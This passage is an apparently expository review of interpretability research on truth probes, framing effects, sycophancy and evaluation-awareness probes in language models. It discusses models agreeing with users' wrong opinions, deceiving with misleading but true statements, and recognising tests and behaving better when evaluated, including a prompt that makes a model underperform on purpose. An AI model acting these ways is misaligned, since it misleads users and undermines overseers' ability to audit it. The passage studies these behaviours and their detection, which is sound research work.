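The stability of the general questions is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on held-out general questions in the conversations being tested. This selected for that stability but not for the reversal on the topic questions. The general questions also kept the higher margin at every layer the researchers analysed.

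A conversation can also change what a question means. After a long exchange in which the assistant has played a conscious being, the "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" might refer to the character. "Yes" would then be correct, and the reversal would partly reflect a change in content. The right answer is also disputed even without the role-play. The researchers included the chakras conversation because they expected its questions to be less ambiguous.

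### What the model answers

Lampinen and colleagues also measured Gemma's behaviour, separately from the probe, by recording how often the model gave the factual answer.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
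| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

After the two long conversations, the model's answers changed on the same topics as the probe's readings. A probe that only predicted the model's answers would have produced much the same pattern, so these cases gave no evidence that the model represented the facts internally while giving answers that contradicted them.

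In other tests, the probe and the answers didn't match. On opposite day, Gemma got only 11.8% of the general questions right, while the researchers had trained the refitted probe to follow the facts. In another test, they added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asked for a review and the assistant criticised its earlier replies. The margin on chakras questions moved back towards the facts, though not above zero. The margin on general questions fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the margin doesn't simply track the model's behaviour. The researchers didn't expect this drop and suggest that criticising its own mistakes might make the model less confident.

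### Live conversations, debates and stories

To see whether it mattered that Gemma hadn't written the conversations, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it. The readings changed in a similar way, which shows that another model's wording has about the same effect as Gemma's own. The test can't show whether producing an answer changes a model more than reading it does, because activations depend only on the tokens. Replaying the live conversation word for word would have produced exactly the same activations.

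A scripted debate gives better evidence about roles. Two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against, and Gemma played both. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Both sides had almost the same earlier text to work from, so the accumulated arguments alone can't explain the swings.

Stories changed the probe readings much less than the conversations did. The user asked for a story, the assistant supplied one, and the user then asked yes/no questions. The readings hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model called Gemma that became conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think that models adapt more when the text casts them in a role than when the pretence is explicit. But the formats also differ in structure,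 since a conversation about chakras contains earlier answers in the assistant's voice that the model can continue, whereas a story puts its claims inside a single long reply. Testing a story told over many turns by an assistant speaking in character would help to separate these effects.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it was worse at using long contexts. The researchers couldn't run the conversation tests on Qwen3 14B because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right even in an empty context, which is close to guessing.

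They also trained 100 CCS probes on Gemma and kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on held-out general questions. In the long conversations, these probes often did worse than chance on the topic questions and sometimes on the general ones too. Burns and colleagues got better results with their misleading prompts, but those prompts were much shorter and less persuasive.

### Belief, role or expected answer

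Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the reversals by describing the model as playing a role, with representations that adapt to its current role. The reversals could instead mean that the conversation changed the model's beliefs, but the debate makes this unlikely, since the model would have to change its mind with every message. Representations that reverse so easily also do poorly on the standards for belief discussed earlier, such as coherence.

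The direction's meaning may also have stayed the same throughout, and the researchers may have given it the wrong name. It could mean something like "what this speaker would sincerely claim", though not simply "the answer expected here" if the refit worked as intended. An ordinary assistant's sincere claims match the facts. On opposite day, the speaker gives wrong answers without meaning them, so its sincere view still matches the facts. In the chakras conversation, the speaker seems to believe what it says, and in the debate the sincere view depends on who is speaking. A question asked after a story comes from outside the fiction, so the assistant's usual views apply again.

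This explanation is close to the role-play account, and the published results fit both. They differ on whether a role changes what the direction represents. If it does, the same reading means different things at different points in the conversation. If the direction always represents the speaker's sincere view, only its value changes.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why such a direction might depend on the surrounding text. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones. On this account, the direction exists because tracking which kind of text it is reading helps a model predict what comes next. Their small artificial model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, and they found supporting patterns in pretrained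 models as well. But if the direction registered only that a whole text was unreliable, the chakras conversation should have reversed the results on the general questions too, whereas the change in Gemma seems to have been limited to the conversation's topic.

A researcher could extend the refit by adding conversations in which a speaker sincerely holds a false view, such as that the earth is flat, and still labeling the answers by the facts. If a linear probe learned to handle these and stayed reliable in new conversations on other topics, the activations must contain an assessment of the facts that is separate from the speaker's view. Failure would be weaker evidence that they lack one, because the assessment might be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

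### A switch between context and stored knowledge

A model that adopts a false claim from its context may still be able to retrieve the correct fact. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, then a question and an instruction to either follow or ignore the context. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this task and looked for the part of the network that controls whether the model follows the context.

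Minder and colleagues ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the outputs of some attention blocks, at the last token, from one run to the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between "London" and "Paris". But when they copied from the run with the instruction to follow the context, a readout of the intermediate layers gave "London" a low probability until after layer 24. They therefore think that the earlier layers encode which source to use and that later layers then retrieve the answer.

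Next, they found a single direction *u*, of length 1, at layer 16 and replaced the activation's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *c* *u*

Setting *c* to 6 makes the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 makes it use stored knowledge. The researchers removed the written instruction and counted a case as correct only if both settings produced the right answer. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked in 73% of cases on the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which had never trained on the task. It worked on the base model only when the prompt included examples. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral models.

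So a model that answers "London" hasn't lost the information that the capital is Paris, because a change along one direction brings that answer back. The model can still reach either answer, but this doesn't show that it represents both at the same time. If the later layers retrieve only the answer selected by that direction, a probe on those layers might find "London" but not "Paris".

Nobody has yet connected this switch with the drift that Lampinen and colleagues found. A researcher could look for the direction in Gemma 3, set it to "stored knowledge" after the chakras conversation, and measure the factuality margin again at a later layer. If the margin became positive, the conversation would have changed which source the model used and left its stored knowledge intact. If it stayed negative, the role might work in another way, perhaps because twenty minutes of conversation in which the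 assistant has declared itself a god is quite different from a false sentence about a capital city.

### The missing causal test

Lampinen and colleagues apply their probe at the answer word, when the answer is already in the text, so the representation it reads can't have caused that answer. They acknowledge that they have no straightforward way to test what the representation does. They also use logistic regression, and Marks and Tegmark found that directions from logistic regression influence a model's verdicts less than equally accurate alternatives do. The probed direction may therefore have little effect on what the model writes next.

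They ran a steering experiment with a different direction, fitted to the token just before the answer. Adding this direction in an empty context made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the questions, but adding it after the chakras conversation made the model more likely to answer "no". On consciousness questions, adding the direction had a similar effect before and after the conversation about consciousness. A researcher who had checked the method only on that conversation would have concluded that it was reliable.

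This shows that an intervention tested in short prompts can have the opposite effect later in a conversation. It doesn't show that the factuality direction has a causal role, since the two directions belong to different tokens. The study covers only a few conversations and concepts, and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the changes. Asking the question could itself have changed the model's role, so the readings may not describe its state during the conversation.

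### Methods that assume fixed meanings

Researchers often label a direction from its behaviour in one set of texts and then apply the label everywhere. Sparse autoencoders invite this use. According to *Priors in Time*, their training objective also contains a hidden assumption about time. It scores the features *z* at each token separately, which amounts to assuming that

*P*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ) = *P*(*z*₁) × … × *P*(*z*ₜ)

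In the models tested, up to 80% of the variance in an activation could be expressed in terms of the activations at the previous 500 tokens, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as the text went on. These results contradict the assumptions that the features active at one token carry no information about those at the next, and that a typical token needs the same number of features wherever it appears. An autoencoder that uses a fixed number of features per token may therefore describe the end of a long conversation less well than its beginning.

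This is an assumption about statistics, and a feature could violate it while keeping the same meaning. Lampinen and colleagues go further and argue that common uses of autoencoders also assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text, which their results call into question. But they didn't test autoencoder features, and if their direction always stood for the speaker's sincere view, its meaning didn't change. Whether or not the meaning changed, an auditor faces the same practical problem, because a label that was accurate in short prompts no longer describes the reading.

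The change is selective, which is a particular problem for lie detection. An auditor might check that a truth probe still works in a long conversation by testing it on a few general facts. After the chakras conversation, the probe would pass this check and still rank false claims about chakras above true ones. The check has to include questions on the topic of the conversation, and the auditor needs to know the right answers to them independently.

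Even a probe that followed the facts perfectly would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Suppose a customer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident, and the model replies that the car passed inspection last month. If it did, the probe would correctly label the reply true, but an auditor would still need to know what the model expected the customer to conclude.

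## Does wording change what the model represents, or only what it answers?

The conversations that reversed the truth probes added a lot of new text, which made it hard to tell changes in content from changes in presentation. Framing effects allow a cleaner comparison. A framing effect occurs when rewording a problem changes people's decisions, even though the facts stay the same.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while others read that 400 people would die under it. In both versions, the second programme had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the first programme, compared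 with only 22% of those who read about deaths.

Saying that 200 of 600 people will live describes the same outcome as saying that 400 will die. Pairs like this help separate what a text says from how a model interprets it, because if the model assesses the two versions differently, the difference must come from the framing.

The two versions may not be equivalent, though. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, in which case the first programme really is better in the first version than in the second. A reader could also reasonably treat the wording as evidence, since an official who talks about lives saved may be recommending the programme. Experimenters can reduce both problems by giving both numbers in both versions and changing only their order.

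### Two explanations

According to the construal hypothesis, a frame changes a model's answer by changing how the model interprets the situation, for instance by leading it to represent the programme as a disaster rather than a rescue. According to the answer hypothesis, the model represents the situation in the same way under both wordings, and the wording only affects a later step that produces the answer.

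| Where the researcher looks | Construal hypothesis | Answer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers, at the end of the description | The model's assessment of the situation differs | The assessment is the same |
| Late layers, just before the answer | The preferred answer differs | The preferred answer differs |

Both hypotheses predict a difference in the late layers, so finding one there doesn't favour either. The token position also matters, because a model can interpret a description at the description's own tokens, and attention may move the result to the answer position only in later layers. A frame could therefore change the interpretation at layer 15 but have no visible effect at the answer position until layer 25.

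### How often framing changes decisions

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 24,070 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They recorded which option a model preferred and then reworded the problem in favour of the other one. Value-tinted framing emphasised a value, such as security, that supports the other option. Temporal framing made the other option's consequences sound immediate and the preferred option's sound distant. Vivid framing described the other option as if it were happening now.

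The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and took the majority. They also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the decision. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped, with the figure for paraphrases in brackets.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Temporal | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
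| Vivid | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Value-tinted framing flipped decisions 15 to 26 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and temporal framing 7 to 18 points more often. Vivid framing flipped decisions no more often than paraphrasing, so without the paraphrasing baseline a researcher might have attributed flips to vividness that any rewording would cause.

The rewrites preserve meaning less closely than the two wordings of the disease problem do. In one moral dilemma, a disaster that "might" end civilisation becomes "certain and absolute". In a temporal example, an option to fund a community's "immediate needs" becomes one to fund its "enduring needs". Both rewrites received the maximum score in the benchmark's quality check, although a competent reader would learn something different from each than from the original. Some of the flips may therefore be reasonable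 reactions to changed content, so the flip rates are an upper limit on framing effects in the strict sense.

### What the logit lens can see

Hwang and colleagues then used the logit lens at the answer position to find the layer at which framing changes the model's preference. For each layer they computed

Δ = [ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(other)] with the frame − [ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(other)] without it

where ℓ is the lens's score for an option's letter. If the scores are 5 and 3 without the frame and 4 and 5 with it, Δ is −1 − 2 = −3. The researchers compared Δ for decisions that flipped with Δ for decisions that didn't. The two were nearly the same in the early and middle layers and separated sharply in the last few. Value-tinted framing was a partial exception, with a modest gap from the middle layers onward.

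Hwang and colleagues suggest that framing affects the model while it selects an answer, without changing its intermediate representations of meaning. That would support the answer hypothesis, but their measurement can't establish it. It compares only the scores for "A" and "B", which are unrelated to the situation until the model connects its preference to them. A model could represent a disaster as more serious throughout the middle layers without raising the score of either letter. The logit lens is also less reliable before the late layers, and the researchers applied it at the answer position, not on the scenario.

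They also examined which words the lens favoured under each frame, but none of these readouts is good evidence that framing changed how the model construed the prompt. Temporal framing brought up "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral, which they interpret as a representation of urgency. But the short-term rewrites use words like "immediately", so the lens may have picked up the prompt's own wording. Vivid framing brought up "tie" in Llama, which they interpret as ambivalence, although the prompt listed "tie" as a permitted answer. Value-tinted framing, which flipped the most decisions, produced mostly fragments of words.

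### Removing the directions that framing changes

The remedy that Hwang and colleagues propose offers some evidence about earlier layers. It has three parts:

- a system prompt that tells the model to rely on its core values
- a steering vector *w*, taken from the model's activations when asked about its values
- a projection that removes the four directions along which temporal and vivid framing move the activations most

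The last two parts change the activation *h* at the final token of the prompt, at a layer 60% to 70% of the way through the network:

*h*\* = *h* + α*w*

*h*′ = *h*\* − Σ (*h*\* · *v*(*i*)) *v*(*i*)

Here α sets the strength of the steering, and *v*(1) to *v*(4) are the four directions. The researchers left out one part at a time to see how the flip rate changed. With Llama, the percentages were as follows:

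| Condition | Value-tinted | Temporal | Vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39.9 | 30.2 | 17.4 |
| Full remedy | 12.8 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Without the system prompt | 23.7 | 39.0 | 31.1 |
| Without steering | 28.7 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Without the projection | 11.9 | 45.6 | 32.5 |

Adding the projection to the other two parts lowered temporal flips from 45.6% to 13.3%. This suggests that some information related to the frame had reached the answer position by that layer and affected the decision, well before the gap in the lens readings appeared.

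However, the remedy without the projection caused more temporal flips than no remedy. The projection may have worked partly by undoing a disturbance that the steering caused. Applying the projection alone and comparing it with removing four random directions would help separate these explanations. Even a clear result wouldn't prove the construal hypothesis, because the four directions might represent words such as "now" and "eventually" rather than an altered view of the situation.

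### Framing in mental-health conversations

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) tested seven small open models on 653 messages, each in six versions. For example, the documentation version rewrites the base message "I've been feeling emotionally unsettled lately" as a clinical note about a patient. The researchers classified a reply as interpretive if it inferred emotional or psychological problems that the message didn't state.

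In a regression across all the models, the odds of an interpretive reply were about six times as high with documentation framing as with the base version (a coefficient of 1.81). Mentioning a mental-health support setting made almost no difference (0.03). The effect's size in individual models is less certain, because the paper gives two rates for Gemma 9B under documentation framing, 0.63 in the main text and 0.96 in the appendix.

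The versions again differ in content. A clinical note implies that a professional is writing, and a more interpretive reply might suit them. The version meant to evoke liability adds a worry that the feelings could affect the user's relationships or daily life.

The researchers also trained probes to predict whether a reply was interpretive, and tested them on a type of framing absent from their training. The probes' balanced accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier given only the prompt's words reached 0.89 to 0.94. The comparison somewhat favors this classifier, since the paper doesn't describe holding out a framing for it. Still, the probe results don't show that the activations contain anything about the frame beyond the prompt's vocabulary.

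A more serious problem is that Bedoui and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the reply, where a probe can detect the reply's style. They also reduced interpretive replies in several models by steering, but they built the steering direction from differences between the two kinds of reply. Their results show that framing affects behaviour, but not whether it affects the model's interpretation of the message.

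### Reading the situation as a set of statements

To test the answer hypothesis properly, researchers need a readout of the situation, not the answer. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces one that returns logical statements. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", it should return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

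They used Tulu 2 13B, an assistant based on Llama 2, and read activations at layer 20 of 40. One linear probe looks for names, and others look for countries, occupations and foods. Each returns the best match at a token, or nothing if no match is strong enough. But a list of names and countries doesn't show who lives where. For that, the method relies on an earlier finding that an activation is roughly a sum of two parts:

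activation on "Alice" = *f*(Alice) + *b*(1)

activation on "Laos" = *f*(Laos) + *b*′(1)

The *f* part represents the word, and the *b* part ties it to other words about the same person. "Bob" and "Peru" have their own matching pair, *b*(2) and *b*′(2).

To learn which *b* parts match, the researchers first made the two people's *b* parts identical. The model could then only guess where each person lived, and gave the correct country a probability of about 0.5. They nudged the activations for a name and a country in various directions, *x* and *y*, and measured the probability of a correct answer, *F*(*x*, *y*). Directions that match restore the correct answer. The second derivative

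*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

gives a matrix that scores how strongly any name and attribute belong together. If "Laos" scores 0.9 with "Alice" and 0.2 with "Bob", the method returns LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Because *H* comes from the effect of changes on the model's answers, it reflects information that the model can use, which an ordinary probe doesn't guarantee.

The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The overlap between decoded and correct statements was within 10% of the overlap they got by questioning the model directly. So the model represents these facts similarly across very different wordings and in another language.

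### A faithful representation behind a biased answer

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to cases where a model's answers depart from the text, including because of gender bias. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), which compares another method with theirs, gives an example in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female. A model answering by stereotype would say the CEO is male. Feng and colleagues report that the decoded statements still matched the text when the model's answers did not. They report the same result in two settings where someone had deliberately interfered with the model or its input.

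They conclude that models often represent the input faithfully but decode it unfaithfully. This supports the answer hypothesis only if the statements decoded from the model's representations show how it interprets the text. A model that answers that the CEO is male may have relied on a stereotyped reading and not used the correct statement. By the misreading test, the decoded statements would then show only what the text says.

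The experiments on *H* show that the links between people and attributes can affect answers in ordinary texts. The researchers could test the biased case by strengthening the link between "CEO" and "female" and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was at least partly using the correct statement, but the stereotype outweighed it. If it doesn't, the model probably answered without using that link.

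The bias test also doesn't test framing, since the wording stays the same. The method would be poor at detecting framing, because it can return only a fixed set of statements about where people live, what they do and what they eat. None of these can express that a situation is alarming or that a programme is a rescue, so the decoded facts could be identical under two frames even if the model's assessment of those facts differed.

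### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. It isn't strictly a framing effect, because "I believe the answer is B" tells the model what the user thinks, which is some evidence about the answer. But the question stays the same, so researchers can ask whether the opinion changes how the model assesses the options or only what it says.

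Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Seven models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Claims of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Agreement was 13.6 points lower on average when the researchers attributed an expert's belief to a third person ("they believe") rather than to the user ("I believe").

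At each layer they used the logit lens to score the options:

score(*x*) = (ℓ(*x*) − lowest ℓ) / (highest ℓ − lowest ℓ)

An option scores 1 if the lens ranks it first and 0 if it ranks it last. In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out. Between layers 16 and 19, the model began to favour the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer when they gave one.

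Wang and colleagues observe that the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when an opinion was present. The opinion seems to have prevented that preference from forming, whereas the paper's title suggests that the model first reaches the truth and then abandons it. This finding fits both the construal hypothesis and an answer step that takes the opinion into account from the start.

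They then swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, this lowered sycophancy by 36% in one direction and raised it to 47% in the other. They made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, so it was bound to change the answer, whatever the model had represented earlier. They also conclude that models don't encode expertise because activations for beginners and experts overlapped at layer 32. A probe in the middle layers would be a better test, since a model might represent the user's expertise without using it to choose a letter.

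*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a tuned lens, which suits earlier layers better than the logit lens, to track the difference between the correct and the sycophantic answer. But its measure also compares two answer tokens, so it shows how much the model favors one answer, not how it interprets the question.

### Does the model register the mistake?

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for the model's assessment separately from its answer. In twelve open models, Pandey identified the attention heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, and those whose output differed most between users with right and wrong opinions. The two sets overlapped by 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The sets of heads for unrelated tasks overlapped much less.

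In Gemma 2 2B, Pandey set the output of the 13 shared heads to zero. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging factual claims went from 69% to 70%. The shared heads therefore help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, but the model doesn't need them to judge an isolated claim. The same comparison in Qwen3 8B is less informative, because accuracy was 50% both before and after, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false question.

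Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. The head comparison alone doesn't establish this, because it averages over prompts, and with a sycophancy rate of 28%, Gemma presumably disagreed with the user on most of them. The signal that an opinion is wrong might be strong when the model disagrees and weak when it agrees. To support Pandey's conclusion, a researcher would have to find the signal on the prompts where the model agreed.

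Changes in training provide better support for the hypothesis that wording changes only what the model answers. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, which cut sycophancy about tenfold. The overlap between the two sets of heads fell only from 57 of the top 72 to 51. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy, which reduced it by 46% in one and 93% in the other but barely changed how well a probe transferred between the two tasks. Training can evidently change sycophancy a great deal while leaving the signal for falsehood in place.

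The timing is less consistent across models. Using the logit lens, Pandey found the strongest sign of a late reversal in Gemma 2 2B and none in Llama 3.1 70B, so the late-layer pattern that Wang and colleagues found in models of about 7 billion parameters may not apply to much larger ones.

For plain facts, the evidence favors the answer hypothesis. Models can represent who lives where, or that a claim is false, and still give a different answer. For assessments, such as how serious a situation is, very little of this evidence helps decide between the two hypotheses.

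### When the probe is what changes

If a probe's readout differs between two wordings in the middle layers, the model's representation may have changed, or the probe may have picked up on the wording. Truth probes that fail on negated sentences show that probes can do this.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) examines how contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised truth probe, responds to negation and rephrasing. It tests 16 models on pairs of statements, one harmful and one acceptable. In some pairs, one statement negates the other, while in others the two express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

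As in the original method, they added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and obtained a probability *p* from the probe. For a statement *S* and its opposite *O*, their contradiction index is

*p*(*S*, yes) × *p*(*O*, yes) + *p*(*S*, no) × *p*(*O*, no)

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.92 for one statement and 0.14 for the other, and "no" the remainder, the index is 0.20. If the probabilities of "yes" are 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, tests whether accepting a statement gets about the same score as rejecting its opposite.

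For a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A pair like "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" would then no longer contain a contradiction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the measures changed as follows:

| Comparison | Change in polar consistency | Change in contradiction index |
|---|---|---|
| Negated pairs and rephrased pairs | 0.030 | 0.073 |
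| Pairs with "not" and pairs with "ttt" | 0.274 | 0.322 |

The probes were therefore much more sensitive to the loss of negation than to the way the pairs were built. Detecting "not" alone wouldn't have separated the harmful statements from the acceptable ones, because the word appeared in about half of each.

Sadiekh and colleagues describe this as robustness to paraphrase, which overstates the result. The rephrased pairs contain different claims, so similar averages across the two datasets don't show that a claim gets the same score when it is reworded. In the smaller models, only 19% of layers had probes that were at least 62.5% accurate. When a probe barely works, we can infer little about the model's representation from whether the probe's output changes.

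### Telling an unstable probe from an unstable representation

A probe's output can change even when the model's representation of the death toll doesn't. Suppose an activation contains two numbers: the death toll in hundreds, and a 1 if the text talks about deaths or a 0 if it talks about lives saved. The two versions of the disease problem then give (4, 1) and (4, 0). If large death tolls in the probe's training texts usually came with the word "die", the probe may have learned to add the two numbers. It would then return 5 for the first version and 4 for the second, although the model represents the same toll in both.

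A researcher can check for this by training one probe only on texts about deaths and another on texts about lives saved, then testing each on the other's texts. In the toy example, the second number is constant within each training set, so both probes have to use the first. Each would then rank death tolls correctly in the other wording, which would show that the representation is stable and the problem was in the original probe. If the model instead encoded the toll in different directions under the two wordings, each probe would work on its own texts and fail on the other's. The researcher should also run the test on two ordinary paraphrases to measure how much accuracy a probe loses from any change of wording.

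This works for facts, because the text supplies the labels, but not for assessments. If describing an outcome in terms of deaths makes a model represent it as more alarming, a probe trained to give both versions the same label could learn to subtract the extra alarm, which would hide the effect the researcher was looking for.

An intervention could test assessments more directly. Researchers would use unrelated texts to find a direction for alarm in the model's activations, then measure it on the description in each version. In the run that mentions deaths, they would lower the activations along that direction to match the other run, then ask the model to choose a programme and, separately, to state how many people would die. Suppose the choice moved towards the one made under the other wording, while the stated toll stayed the same and random changes of equal size had no such effect. The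 wording would then have affected the choice through the model's interpretation. If the choice did not change, the answer hypothesis would become more likely, provided the direction did measure alarm. The scenarios would have to be new, because models have almost certainly read about the disease problem in training.

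## Do probes detect that a model thinks it is being tested, or only the look of a test?

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will behave the same way in ordinary use. If the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the results overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. A model might also suspect a test without mentioning it, so researchers have looked for the suspicion in its activations.

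Confusing how a text looks with how the model interprets it is especially harmful when a probe is used to check whether the model thinks it is being tested. A student may paste a multiple-choice homework question into a chatbot, and a researcher may write a test that reads like a message from a worried friend. A probe that detects only the look of a test would flag the homework and miss the researcher's test. An auditor who trusted it might discard valid results because the questions had lettered options, or accept good behaviour as genuine when the model had recognised the test.

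This ability is usually called evaluation awareness, but papers define it differently. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to distinguish testing from deployment, meaning ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues describe models that infer they are under evaluation and adjust their responses. A model could meet the first definition just by having different activations for exam questions and chat messages, but to meet the second it must interpret its situation as an evaluation.

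### The first probes

Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether it knew it was being evaluated, and supplied either "Yes" or "No" as its answer. They used the difference between the average activations on the two answers as a direction. To score a prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

At layer 23 of 80, the probe's AUROC was 0.816 on a set of prompts labelled as testing or deployment. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. These baselines are weak because none of them would detect exam wording. The researchers also chose the layer using the same prompts. In the published examples, the answer "Yes"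 always indicates a test, so the probe's direction may partly represent agreement.

The probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such tests may already seem artificial to models. But *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a workshop abstract of the same study, defines inauthentic prompts as those that don't look like real-world prompts, so a high score could reflect a prompt's appearance alone. The probe also classified some real users' requests as tests when they resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the two numbers in a list that don't repeat.

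Steering gave little evidence that the model used the direction. The researchers told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. This doesn't show that the probe had found the wrong thing, since a model told to underperform can do so without suspecting a test. Recovery is also not a very specific measure, since a sparse autoencoder feature for Japanese emoticons recovered up to 21.8%, close to the best feature's 25%.

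### Separating format from context

Evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks with fixed layouts, and deployment prompts from chat logs, so a probe can separate them by layout. To break this link, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format independently:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | User messages from ShareGPT, rewritten as benchmark questions |
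| **Casual format** | First lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

Devbunova took the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token and trained two kinds of linear probe. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and casual user messages, 1,076 of each, matched for length. The paired probe learned from all four groups, labelled by context. At layer 24, they classified the following percentages of prompts as evaluation:

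| Probe | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe labelled nearly every user message as an evaluation once it was rewritten to look like a benchmark question, and it missed every casually worded evaluation. Probes at the other reported layers gave almost the same result. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites at first included filled-in answers, and removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

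### Why paired training helps

Suppose that a probe scores a prompt by

score = *a* × format + *b* × context

where format is 1 for a benchmark layout and 0 for a casual one, and context is 1 for an evaluation and 0 for deployment. The probe answers "evaluation" if the score is above 5.

In standard training, format and context are either both 1 or both 0, so the scores are *a* + *b* and 0. A probe with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0 and one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 10 are both always right, so the data can't distinguish them. Paired training adds user messages in a benchmark layout, which score *a*, and casual evaluations, which score *b*. To classify all four groups correctly, *a* must be below 5 and *b* above 5, so the probe can no longer rely on layout.

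"Context" here could be any difference between evaluation and deployment prompts within each format. All of the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts originally came from ShareGPT, so the paired probe could have learned which topics ShareGPT users write about. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and another language model wrote the benchmark versions of the user messages. Devbunova tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, which would have contained the same clues. Devbunova acknowledges that the MuTual lines are only a proxy for casual evaluation, and a single line of dialogue without the rest of its exercise leaves little to evaluate.

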